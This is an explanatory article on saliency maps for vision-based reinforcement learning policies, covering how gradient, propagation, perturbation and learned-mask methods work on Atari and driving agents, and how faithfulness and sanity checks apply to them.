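# Saliency maps for vision-based control policies, their sanity checks and their known failures

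## What is a saliency map of a control policy supposed to show?

A saliency map scores each pixel, region or object in an image by its importance to something a neural network computed from that image, and usually shows the scores as a heat map laid over the image. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers. They have since applied them to agents, which are programs that play a video game, steer a car or move a robot arm, though mainly as an exploratory tool, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) found 32 papers that use saliency maps to explain an agent's single actions. Most of their experiments used games for the Atari 2600, an early home console.

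### One frame of Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. Kumaran and Hassabis pointed out in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that a person already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, while a learning program has only the pixels, the paddle control and the score.

An observation is what the program receives at a given moment, such as when the ball is falling and the paddle is a little too far to the right. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that shrinks the screen of 210 × 160 coloured pixels to a grey image of 84 × 84, then combines the last four such images into one observation. This is called frame stacking, and it is used because a single still image shows the ball's position but not its direction,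 so a rising ball and a falling ball can look identical. Even this small observation contains 28,224 numbers, and a saliency map has to show which of them matter.

The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns the observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Suppose that for this frame it gives 80% to moving left, 10% to staying put and 10% to moving right. Whether those are good probabilities depends on the points still to come, which reinforcement learning researchers add up with a discount:

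R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) uses the following definitions. The Q-value of an action is the expected R if the agent takes that action now and then follows its policy. The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. If the Q-values for left, stay and right are 5, 3 and 2, the state value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.5, and the advantages are +0.5, −1.5 and −2.5.

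A network can learn such a policy by reinforcement learning, in which it acts and its weights are adjusted according to the rewards that follow. The network of Mnih and colleagues outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action at the next step. Apart from some random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Other designs, including the one that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, produce action probabilities and a state value from a single network. In imitation learning, the network instead learns to predict an expert's recorded action for each observation. Greydanus and colleagues trained a few of their Atari agents this way, with a stronger agent as the expert. A policy learned by imitation may not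 estimate value, in which case the action is the only output a map can explain.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

Greydanus and colleagues wanted one map to identify the information in the current frame that the policy uses to select its action, and a second map to do the same for the state value. This aim is separate from how a method computes the scores, such as by taking gradients or blurring patches.

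When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the obvious question is what in the picture produced that label. With the Breakout network, we can ask why "left" is at 80%, why the situation is worth 4.5, or why left is worth more than right. The answers may involve different pixels, and a method that handles one question well may handle another badly. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) scored five methods separately on state values and action values, and found that their performance differed considerably between the two.

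Unlike a classifier's label, a policy's action affects its next input. A move to the left, for example, changes the next frame. Mnih and colleagues worried that this could cause problems in training, because a change in the preferred action changes the data the network learns from. It also makes policies harder to explain. A competent Breakout policy keeps its paddle close to where the ball will land, so the positions of ball and paddle are correlated across nearly all the frames it produces. Hours of recorded play may therefore contain few frames that could reveal whether the policy relies on the ball or the paddle.

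The reward for a move can also arrive thousands of steps later. A map of one observation cannot mark an event that has not happened yet, so at best it can mark present signs of that event.

Finally, nobody has a correct map to compare against. With the photograph, one can at least outline the dog and see whether the map falls inside the outline, though even for classifiers this is a crude check, since a network may recognise dogs by the lawn. For "move left", it is hard to know whether to outline the ball, the paddle, a gap in the bricks, or all of them.

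Despite these difficulties, researchers have drawn broad conclusions from the maps. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Those 11 papers made 46 separate claims. Every claim equated the highlighted area with the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed what the policy had learned. Only three claims came with additional experimental evidence.

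### Three meanings of "the policy uses the ball"

It is unclear what a saliency map should show, partly because "the policy uses the ball" can mean three things. It may mean that the output is sensitive to the ball's pixels, so that changing only those pixels in the observation changes the action probabilities. It may mean that the ball matters to behaviour, so that the paddle goes somewhere else if the ball is moved in the game itself and the game draws a normal frame. Changing the game or scene in this way, rather than the finished picture, is called a state intervention. Or it may mean that the network encodes the ball, so that someone could recover the ball's position from the network's internal activations, typically by training a small extra model to predict it.

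Atrey and colleagues recommend a template for claims that separately names the salient concept, the representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the behaviour that supposedly results. The popular claim that Breakout agents aim the ball at tunnels in the brick wall needs all three, but a bright patch on the tunnel shows only that the tunnel is salient.

An object can matter to a policy in one of these senses but not in another. If the ball is blurred only in the newest of the four stacked frames, the three older frames still show where it was and which way it was going. The action probabilities may therefore hardly change, and a map made by blurring that one frame would leave the ball dark, even though the paddle follows the ball when someone moves it in the game. Greydanus and colleagues saw something similar in Pong, a table-tennis game in which the agent and a computer-controlled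 opponent each have a paddle. Their agent won over 95% of the time, but while the ball was approaching, the map highlighted very little besides the agent's own paddle. They attributed this to the fully predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. Their network's memory of earlier frames may also be part of the reason, since their method blurred only the current frame. Under either explanation, the dark ball does not show that the ball had no influence on play.

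Conversely, a policy's output can be sensitive to the pixels of a region whose normal contents don't affect its behaviour. Pasting a grey square onto an empty part of the screen may make the action probabilities jump, although nothing in the game corresponds to the square. The altered image is off-distribution (unlike any in the policy's training data), and Atrey and colleagues caution that the network's function may not be well defined for such images.

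Encoding without any effect on action is easy to construct in the network that Wang and colleagues designed. It has one branch for the state value and another for the advantages, and it adds the two to get Q-values:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

Here s is the observation and a is an action. V(s) is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action ranks highest. If the displayed score affects only the value branch, the score can be decoded from the network's activations but has no effect on the choice of action.

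Most saliency methods measure some form of sensitivity to pixels, the first meaning, but people tend to use the results to make claims about behaviour or about what the network has learned.

### A wrong map and a bad policy

When a saliency map is surprising, the map may be wrong, marking parts of the image that the policy ignores, and the remedy is a different saliency method. But the map may also be right and the policy bad, because the policy relies on a spurious cue that happened to accompany success in training and will not always do so. The policy then needs more or different training.

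Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) reported an example from Pong in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The game's code makes the enemy paddle follow the ball constantly, so an agent can do well by positioning its own paddle by the enemy's, without much regard for the ball. They trained agents that scored highly and whose saliency maps marked both paddles and the ball, which looks like a sensible way to play. When they made the enemy invisible without changing how it played, the agents failed even to catch the ball.

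The collapse alone does not prove that the policy relied on the enemy's paddle, because a Pong screen with no enemy is itself an unfamiliar image. But the game's code shows why this shortcut would work, and Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault in a different kind of agent, one that decides from a list of named objects and relations, by deleting the enemy's position from the relations it could use. If their diagnosis is right, the map correctly marked the paddle as something the policy relied on, but it did not show how much the policy relied on it or why. Readers who expect a Pong player to watch the ball will fill in those details from that expectation.

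Policies like this are probably common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested Atari agents on simplified versions of their training games. Unlike people, the agents did far worse on the simplified versions, across several algorithms and network designs. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to consistent reliance on shortcuts. So an odd-looking map of a high-scoring agent doesn't prove that the saliency method has failed.

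### Faithful, plausible, and what a sanity check can prove

Research on explanations distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. The scores in a faithful map match the real effect of the marked features on the policy's output, while a plausible map marks what a person would expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction for language software, where they found that many authors conflated the two, and it applies readily to policies. If a Pong policy relies only on the enemy's paddle, a map that marks only that paddle is faithful but implausible. A map that marks only the ball is more dangerous, because it is plausible but unfaithful and gives its reader no reason to look further. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was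 correct or the explanation is faithful.

It is easy to mistake a plausible map for a faithful one. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) reports that maps of an agent in a shooting game were bright around the monster, and takes this as a sign that the network "conducts a reasonable learning". That may be true, but the evidence is only that the map highlighted what the researchers thought should matter. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

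The remaining option is to use sanity checks, which are tests that every faithful map must pass. One well-known check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and tests whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned, and the method fails. Passing does not prove that a map is faithful. If a perfectly faithful map is shifted ten pixels to the left, it still changes whenever the weights change, so it passes even though it marks the wrong things in every frame. In general, one counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require a very large number of cases or even every possible input, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe of tests that compare explanations across similar inputs.

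It also takes care to choose a test that every faithful map must pass. Jacovi and Goldberg found that evaluations of faithfulness rest on a few assumptions, often unstated. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This can be false in Pong, where a policy that follows the ball and a policy that follows the enemy's paddle may make the same moves through whole games of ordinary play. A faithful method ought to give them different maps. Another assumption is that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This doesn't hold for the ball's direction in a frame stack, which depends on the difference between two frames and can't be read from either one alone.

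Researchers have been slow to agree on better tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and conclusions that vary across tasks and models. In reinforcement learning, only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field compare their explanations with those of another method. Jacovi and Goldberg propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with an assessment of how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. An explanation simplifies the model and must lose something, so every method will be unfaithful somewhere. For a Breakout policy, a method might be reliable while the ball is in open space but unreliable once it is among the bricks.

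## How is a saliency map computed for a policy?

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* sorts saliency methods into those that take gradients, those that pass the policy's output back through the network's layers under modified rules, and those that alter part of the image and run the network again. Researchers have also trained a second network to produce the map. A high score means something different under each procedure, so two maps of the same frame can differ even when both are computed correctly.

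### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Wang and colleagues computed it for the value and advantage branches of their network and displayed its absolute size:

value map = |∂V(s) / ∂s|

advantage map = |∂A(s, a*) / ∂s|

Here s is the observation and a* is the action with the highest advantage. One forward pass through the network computes the output. One backward pass, the same operation that training uses, then computes the derivatives for all the pixels at once. Papers often call the result a Jacobian map because a matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian.

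In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright on the score display and along the road, especially near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map stayed almost dark on an open road and lit up when a car was directly ahead. That fits the game, since steering hardly matters until a car is in the way. Wang and colleagues printed maps for only two moments of play, though, so the pattern may not hold throughout a race.

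A high gradient score means that a slight change to a pixel would change the output steeply. It doesn't measure the effect of removing an object such as a ball, which would change several pixels by a large amount at once. Even for a single pixel, the effect of a large change can differ from what the gradient suggests. Suppose an output depends on the brightness x of one pixel, from 0 to 1, as min(2x, 1). Around x = 0.9 the output is constant, so the gradient is 0 and the pixel is dark on the map, but blacking out the pixel would drop the output from 1 to 0.

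Integrated gradients, a method from image classification, deals with this case by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline image b, often all black, to the real image x:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between b and x

In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first five-ninths of the path and 0 afterwards, which averages 10/9. The score is then 0.9 × 10/9 = 1, the output lost by blacking out the pixel. Over a whole image, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Every step along the path requires a forward and a backward pass. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always scores 0, so a map with a black baseline can't mark a black object. Researchers can also run the calculation on a hidden layer instead of the pixels, and have done so for the platform game CoinRun.

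Greydanus and colleagues raised a different objection to gradient maps. Changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image the game would never draw, so the map may describe how the policy responds to changes that have no physical meaning. Plain gradient maps are also noisy. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro compared six gradient-based methods on Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They found the plain gradient poorly suited to debugging because noise often mixed with the important features.

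### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Several methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures. Most vision networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In an ordinary backward pass, a unit whose input was negative blocks the gradient. Guided backpropagation also blocks any negative gradient that arrives at a unit:

passed back = g if the unit's input and g are both positive, otherwise 0

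Here g is the gradient arriving from the layer above. The method still takes one forward and one backward pass, but the result is no longer the derivative of the output. A high score means that the pixel feeds an unbroken chain of units that push the output up. The score leaves out anything along the way that pushes the output down. Pixels can still have negative scores, because the first layer's weights can be negative and the backward pass applies no ReLU after them.

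Rosynski and colleagues judged guided backpropagation the best of the six methods because it marked most of the features in both games and kept marking them from frame to frame. These qualities make a map readable, but an unfaithful map could have them too. Their use of the method for debugging is more persuasive. One of their agents scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, which gave no sign of a fault. The maps of its value branch were strong but chaotic, and this led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in the code that merged the value and advantage branches.

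Grad-CAM works on a convolutional layer inside the network. Such a layer applies a set of learned filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight and adds the maps up:

αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Here y is the chosen output and Aₖ is the k-th feature map. The method needs one forward pass and a backward pass down to the chosen layer. The map has that layer's resolution, and the software enlarges it to cover the frame. In Wang and colleagues' network, an 84 × 84 frame shrinks to a grid of 20 × 20 at the first convolutional layer and 7 × 7 at the third. One cell of the 7 × 7 grid covers a square 12 pixels wide, far bigger than a Breakout ball.

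The maps therefore depend heavily on the choice of layer. Rosynski and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM results from the first layer. At higher layers the maps located objects less precisely and were more often inverted, with the background bright and the objects dark. But each first-layer filter responds to a simple local pattern, and the averaging gives it a single weight for the whole screen. If the ball and a digit of the score both activate the same filter, both light up, even if only the ball affects the action. A high value on the map means that filters with a positive average influence on the action are active at that spot.

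Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to emphasise the particular fish that the submarine was fleeing or chasing, but they found no visible relation between the highlighted objects and the action taken. The averaging may explain this result, as they suspected.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to divide among the pixels. It starts with, say, the Q-value of the chosen action and hands it back one layer at a time, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) describes. Each unit distributes its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

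Rᵢ = sum over j of [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (sum over k of aₖwₖⱼ)] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −1, the formula gives them 9 and −3. A rule that counts only positive contributions would give them 6 and 0. The αβ rule lets the user set how heavily positive and negative contributions count.

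LRP takes about as much compute as a gradient, one forward and one backward pass, but it needs access to every weight and activation. A high score means that a pixel received a large share of the output under the chosen rule. No rule is standard, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* states that the modeller is free to decide what "relevance" means.

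Huber, Schiller and André proposed a selective version for reinforcement learning agents in 2019. In the convolutional layers, it assigns all of a unit's relevance to the input that contributed most. In the example with contributions of 2 and 1, the first input would get all 6. This makes the maps sparser and easier to read, but they omit inputs that contributed nearly as much.

### Hiding one patch at a time

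Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. They change part of the image, run the policy again and record the difference. The oldest, occlusion sensitivity, slides a square patch of one colour across the frame:

score of a patch = q(I) − q(I′)

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the patch covered, and q is the Q-value of the action the policy originally chose. If the policy chose "left" and covering the ball lowers the Q-value of "left" from 5 to 3, the ball scores 2. A high score means that covering this patch with this colour lowered the policy's Q-value for its chosen action.

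Smaller patches give finer maps but require many more passes through the policy. On an 84 × 84 frame, patches of 2 × 2 pixels need 1,764 passes, plus one for the original frame, and single pixels need 7,056. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* measured 2.8 seconds per map for 2 × 2 patches and about 11 seconds for single pixels on one graphics card.

A square of solid colour removes the ball but adds edges and a shade that the policy may react to. Greydanus and colleagues therefore blurred the frame locally:

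Φ(I, i, j) = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, made with a blur 3 pixels wide. M is a soft spot centred on pixel (i, j), close to 1 in the middle and fading to 0 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the result is blurred near (i, j) and sharp elsewhere. In Pong this smears the ball, which makes its position uncertain without inserting a new object. The score is half the squared change in the network's output:

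S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

For the action map, u is the list of logits, the raw numbers the network converts into action probabilities. For the value map, u is the state value. Because one network produces both outputs, the same passes can be used for both maps. On their 80 × 80 frames, Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 passes on altered frames and one on the original. A video of one 2,000-frame episode, the length they used, takes over half a million passes.

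They chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper, but this affects what a high score means. Logits of 2.08, 0 and 0 for left, stay and right give probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. If a blur lowers the first logit by 1, the score is ½ and the probability of moving left falls to about 60%. If a blur raises all three logits by 1, the score is 1.5, three times as high, and the probabilities do not change at all. A bright spot on the action map thus shows that the output vector moved, and the policy may still choose exactly as before. (SARFA, a later method that can use the same blur, scores changes specific to the chosen action.)

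Greydanus and colleagues point out that their score approximates the squared gradient in the direction of the blur, which ties the map to a visually meaningful change. But a region without detail always scores zero, because blurring doesn't change it. If a driving policy used the colour of the sky to tell day from night, the middle of the sky would still be dark on the map. A black patch on a black background would also score zero.

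### Hiding many parts at once

Hiding one patch at a time fails when either of two objects is enough to produce the action. Suppose a Pac-Man policy outputs 1 if at least one of two nearby ghosts is visible and 0 if neither is. When both are visible, covering either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a saliency score of 0. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) make the general criticism that methods that alter one local region ignore combinations of regions.

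RISE, which researchers developed for image classifiers, covers random parts of the frame instead. It generates N coarse random grids of ones and zeros, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the frame, multiplies the frame by each and records the output:

S(λ) = 1/(pN) × sum over i of q(I × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel, Mᵢ is the i-th mask, and p is the probability that a grid cell stays visible. A pixel's score is roughly the average output over the masks that leave it visible. Suppose p is one half, and a Q-value is 5 when the ball is visible and 3 when it is hidden. The ball then scores 5, and empty background scores 4 because the ball is visible in half of the masks that leave the background visible.

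So only the differences between scores matter, and they can be small compared with the scores. This is probably one reason many RISE maps look washed out. Zuo and colleagues measured how strongly each method concentrates its scores on a few pixels, where 0% means that every pixel scores the same. RISE reached 2% or less in all six of their games and driving tasks. RISE also needs many masks, because chance patterns fade slowly as masks are added. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* used 1,000 masks, which takes about 1.5 seconds per map.

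LIME first cuts the frame into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It blacks out random combinations of them, records the output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

q(I′) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

zₖ is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fit gives more weight to images close to the original. The weight wₖ is the superpixel's score, its average effect on the output as other superpixels are shown and hidden. If each of the two ghosts is hidden in half of the samples and all samples are weighted equally, LIME gives both ghosts a score of ½, whereas patch-by-patch occlusion gives them a score of zero.

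Its weak point is how it divides the image into superpixels. If the software merges a small ball with the background around it, the ball cannot receive its own score. Zuo and colleagues found the superpixels too large to pick out specific regions in their games. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tested three common segmentation algorithms and found that the choice also determines how long each map takes to compute. At their slowest settings, one algorithm took 3.9 seconds per map and another took 33.6.

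These settings affect what a reader sees in the map. According to the same paper, people often adjust them by hand until the maps look reasonable. This can hide evidence that the policy relies on something odd.

### Removing whole objects

An Atari screen consists of a small number of objects, so one can score those directly. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) detects the objects in a frame, removes each in turn and records the change in the Q-value:

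w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

The method takes one pass for the original frame and one more for each object, so a frame with Pac-Man and four ghosts takes six passes, compared with hundreds for a blur map. A positive w marks an object whose removal lowers the expected reward, which the paper calls "good", while a negative w marks a "bad" object, such as a ghost.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, built object recognition into the agents and used it to compute object maps. Their recogniser uses template matching, which compares a small stored picture of each object with every position on the screen. This works well in games that always draw an object, such as a ghost, with the same few pixels, but much worse on camera images.

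Object maps are the easiest to read, but they can only mark features that someone has made a detector template for. If a policy reacts to the score display or to a flicker at the edge of the screen, and that feature has no template, the map will not show it. Removing an object also leaves a gap that must be filled. Zuo and colleagues report that Iyer and colleagues used a constant grey, which brings back the unfamiliar patches that blurring was meant to avoid. The labels "good" and "bad" describe the network's estimate for an altered picture and do not establish that the agent would score fewer points in a game without the object.

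### Training a network to draw the map

Instead of testing patches one by one, a second network can learn to predict which parts of a frame the policy needs. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, trained such a network on 50,000 pairs of observations and actions recorded from a finished policy. For each observation s, it outputs a mask g(s) with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Training leaves the policy f unchanged and adjusts the mask to minimise

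½ ‖f(g(s) × s) − a‖² + α‖g(s)‖₁

Here, a is the action the policy took on the full image. The first term penalises masks that change the action, and the second penalises the total brightness of the mask, so α controls how small the marked area becomes. A pixel with a high score belongs to a small part of the image that is enough to reproduce the action. In Duckietown, a simulator in which a small robot car follows a lane, the masks kept the white edge line and the yellow dashed line. As Shi and colleagues raised α, the masks narrowed to the inner sides and nearer parts of the lines.

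They also let the policy drive on masked images alone, and it earned more reward than on full images on nine of ten maps. They took this as a sign that the masks capture the relevant information. But the result also counts against the masks as explanations of the original policy. If the car drives better with the background hidden, the background must have influenced the original policy, and a faithful saliency map should have marked it.

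Zuo and colleagues developed the idea further with a system called VisionMask, which draws a separate mask mᵢ for each possible action i. It fills the hidden area with a reference value r:

masked frame = s × mᵢ + r × (1 − mᵢ)

Under the training objective, the policy should choose its original action when it receives the mask for that action, and should favour that action less when it receives the masks for other actions. Given the part of the frame outside a mask, it should assign roughly equal probability to all actions. A final term keeps the size of the masks near a set limit.

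When frames of Super Mario Bros. were masked with VisionMask's maps, the policy chose its original action 95.9% of the time, compared with 16.9% for maps made by local blurring. The comparison favours VisionMask because its training optimises almost exactly this measure, while Greydanus and colleagues did not design their blurring scores to multiply an image. The fill value also matters. When Zuo and colleagues changed the reference value from the background colour to black, the concentration of the scores on few pixels dropped from 62.3% to 28.5%.

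Once trained, a mask network computes each map in a single pass, without access to the policy's weights. Training requires that access because the gradient has to pass back through the policy to reach the mask. Unlike a patch-by-patch method, a mask network could also learn to leave a pattern that triggers the right action, even if the policy ordinarily relies on something else. This is possible because the network processes the whole frame and can leave any part of it visible.

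### Which frame does the map mark?

A gradient method treats the four frames of a stack as separate inputs and returns a map for each, so someone has to choose which to show. Rosynski and colleagues usually showed the map for the newest frame, but for a Breakout agent they also made guided backpropagation maps for the three older ones. In each of these, scores were positive where the ball had been in that frame and negative around its current position. A network that works out the ball's direction by subtracting one frame from another would produce such opposite signs. Adding the maps together would make the positive and negative scores cancel, and taking absolute values would hide the difference in sign.

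Grad-CAM cannot separate the frames, because the first convolutional layer combines them. Its Breakout maps showed a trail of past ball positions, but not which frames the policy relied on.

With perturbation, the experimenter chooses which frames to alter. Blurring only the newest frame can leave the ball dark on the map. Covering the same patch in all four frames hides a stationary object completely, but it will miss a moving ball in some frames because the ball's position changes. Shi and colleagues apply one mask to the whole stack, which causes a related problem. To preserve a ball's motion, the mask must include its entire trail, so the map cannot show which position mattered.

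### Causes that lie in earlier frames

Some policies use a memory instead of a stack of frames, or in addition to one. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from each step to the next and combines it with the new frame. An enemy that left the screen 20 frames ago can therefore still affect the action, even though it doesn't appear in the current frame. Because Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, their maps measure what that frame adds to what the network has already stored.

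They tested the memory separately by shrinking its numbers by 1% and recording how much the action probabilities changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle, though they warned that a policy might be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Space Invaders showed no clear pattern. Because the test gives only one number per time step, it can suggest when memory matters but cannot identify which frame or object the stored information came from.

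One could alter a patch of an earlier frame and run the network forward again from there. With 256 patches per frame and a history of 20 frames, doing this for every patch takes 256 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 53,760 passes for a single decision. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass through the stored steps gives the gradients for all the earlier frames. Rosynski and colleagues made a map this way for a frame nine steps back. Both approaches keep the rest of the recorded game fixed, so they ignore that altering an early frame could have changed the policy's actions and, through them, the later frames.

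### When the action is a number

A classifier has a score for "dog", and a game-playing network has a Q-value or a logit for "left", but a policy that steers a car may output only a speed and an angle. The user then has to decide what to use in place of the class score. The gradient of the steering angle is well defined, and so is the squared change in any list of outputs. Shi and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they argue that popular explanation methods generally depend on class information and cannot be carried over directly to such tasks.

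Each component of the action can have its own map, one for speed and one for steering. Alternatively, a single map can use the squared change in the whole action, as the training objective of Shi and colleagues does. Suppose the policy outputs a speed of 0.6 and a steering value of 0.1, both on a normalised scale. If hiding a lane marking changes the steering to 0.4, the score is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. If hiding it lowers the speed to 0.3 instead, the score is the same, although the steering change might take the car off the road and the speed change would only slow it down. Squaring also discards the direction of the change, so equal steering changes to the left and right get the same score. For policies that output a probability distribution over continuous actions, the log-probability of the action taken can serve as the class score. For robot policies built on vision-language models, maps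 can also use the network's attention weights or its response to changes in the scene.

### The methods compared

The pass counts below are for one map of one output and exclude training. The counts for occlusion, RISE and LIME assume 84 × 84 frames and settings from *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per map | Main free settings |
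|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Frame shown, signed or absolute values |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | Baseline image, number of steps |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients at every ReLU | 1 forward, 1 backward | Frame shown, scaling of colours |
| Grad-CAM | One convolutional layer and its gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Layer |
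| Relevance propagation | All weights and activations | 1 forward, 1 backward | Rule for each layer |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | 1,765 with 2 × 2 patches | Patch size, colour |
| Local blur of Greydanus and colleagues | Outputs only | 257 on 80 × 80 frames | Blur radius, spot size, spacing |
| RISE | Outputs only | 1,000 | Number of masks, grid size, share left visible |
| LIME | Outputs only | 1,000 to 3,000 | Segmentation algorithm, number of samples |
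| Object masking | Outputs and an object detector | 1 plus the number of objects | Templates, filling |
| Learned mask | Gradients in training, then images only | 1 through the mask network | Size penalty, filling, network design |

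## Does the map explain the chosen action or the value of the situation?

A saliency map explains one output of the network, which the researcher selects from the several that a policy usually has. For a network that estimates Q-values, the natural output to explain is the Q-value of the chosen action, which combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. According to *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, people who map such agents often ignore the ambiguity about which of the two the map explains. Their maps can then correctly show what affects the Q-value but mislead readers about why the policy chose the action.

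### A ball and a score display

Consider a game with two actions and a screen with two features, a ball and a score display. Let b be 1 when the ball is visible and 0 when someone blanks it, and let s be the same for the score display. Suppose the network has learned these Q-values:

Q(left) = 2s + b

Q(right) = 2s − b

With both features visible, Q(left) is 3 and Q(right) is 1, so the policy moves left. The two Q-values differ by 2b. The score display raises both equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

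An occlusion map ranks the features the other way round. Blanking the score display lowers Q(left) by 2, while blanking the ball lowers it by only 1. The gradient of Q(left) is also 2 for s and 1 for b. The squared-change formula of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to the two Q-values, makes the ratio even larger:

score display: ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4

ball: ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1

These calculations are correct, and the network's estimate depends more on the score display than on the ball. But it is a mistake to read the map as the reason for moving left.

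Subtracting what the two actions have in common fixes this. The average of the Q-values is 2s, so the advantage of left over the average is 2s + b − 2s = b. Its gradient is 0 with respect to s and 1 with respect to b.

The imbalance can be much larger in real games. Wang and colleagues report that an agent trained on Seaquest had an average state value of about 15, but an average gap of only 0.04 between the values of the best and second-best actions. Suppose that hiding the submarine's oxygen gauge lowers every Q-value by 0.15, which is 1% of the state value, and that hiding a nearby fish lowers only the chosen action's Q-value, by 0.04. The gauge would score nearly four times as high as the fish on an occlusion map, although only the fish affects the choice.

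*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports that four of its five methods regularly marked the in-game score, which is a good indicator of the value of the situation. To find out whether the score display also affects the agent's moves, one has to change the score in the game, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar.

### Separate maps for value and advantage

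The two-branch network of Wang and colleagues makes it easy to separate what explains the state value from what explains the choice of action. They gave the state value its own branch because training requires a good estimate of it in every situation, while the choice of action hardly matters in many. In the ball-and-score game, the value branch would output 2s and the advantage branch b and −b. The value map would correctly mark only the score display, and the advantage map would correctly mark only the ball. The Enduro maps fit this pattern, with the score display bright on the value map.

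If a policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state value equals that Q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action is always 0 and its gradient map is blank. The network avoids this by subtracting the average advantage over all actions. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the highest advantage, which keeps the textbook meaning of advantage, but they preferred the average because it made training more stable. With the average subtracted, the value branch estimates the average Q-value, which is 2 in the example, although the expected return of a policy that always moves left there is 3.

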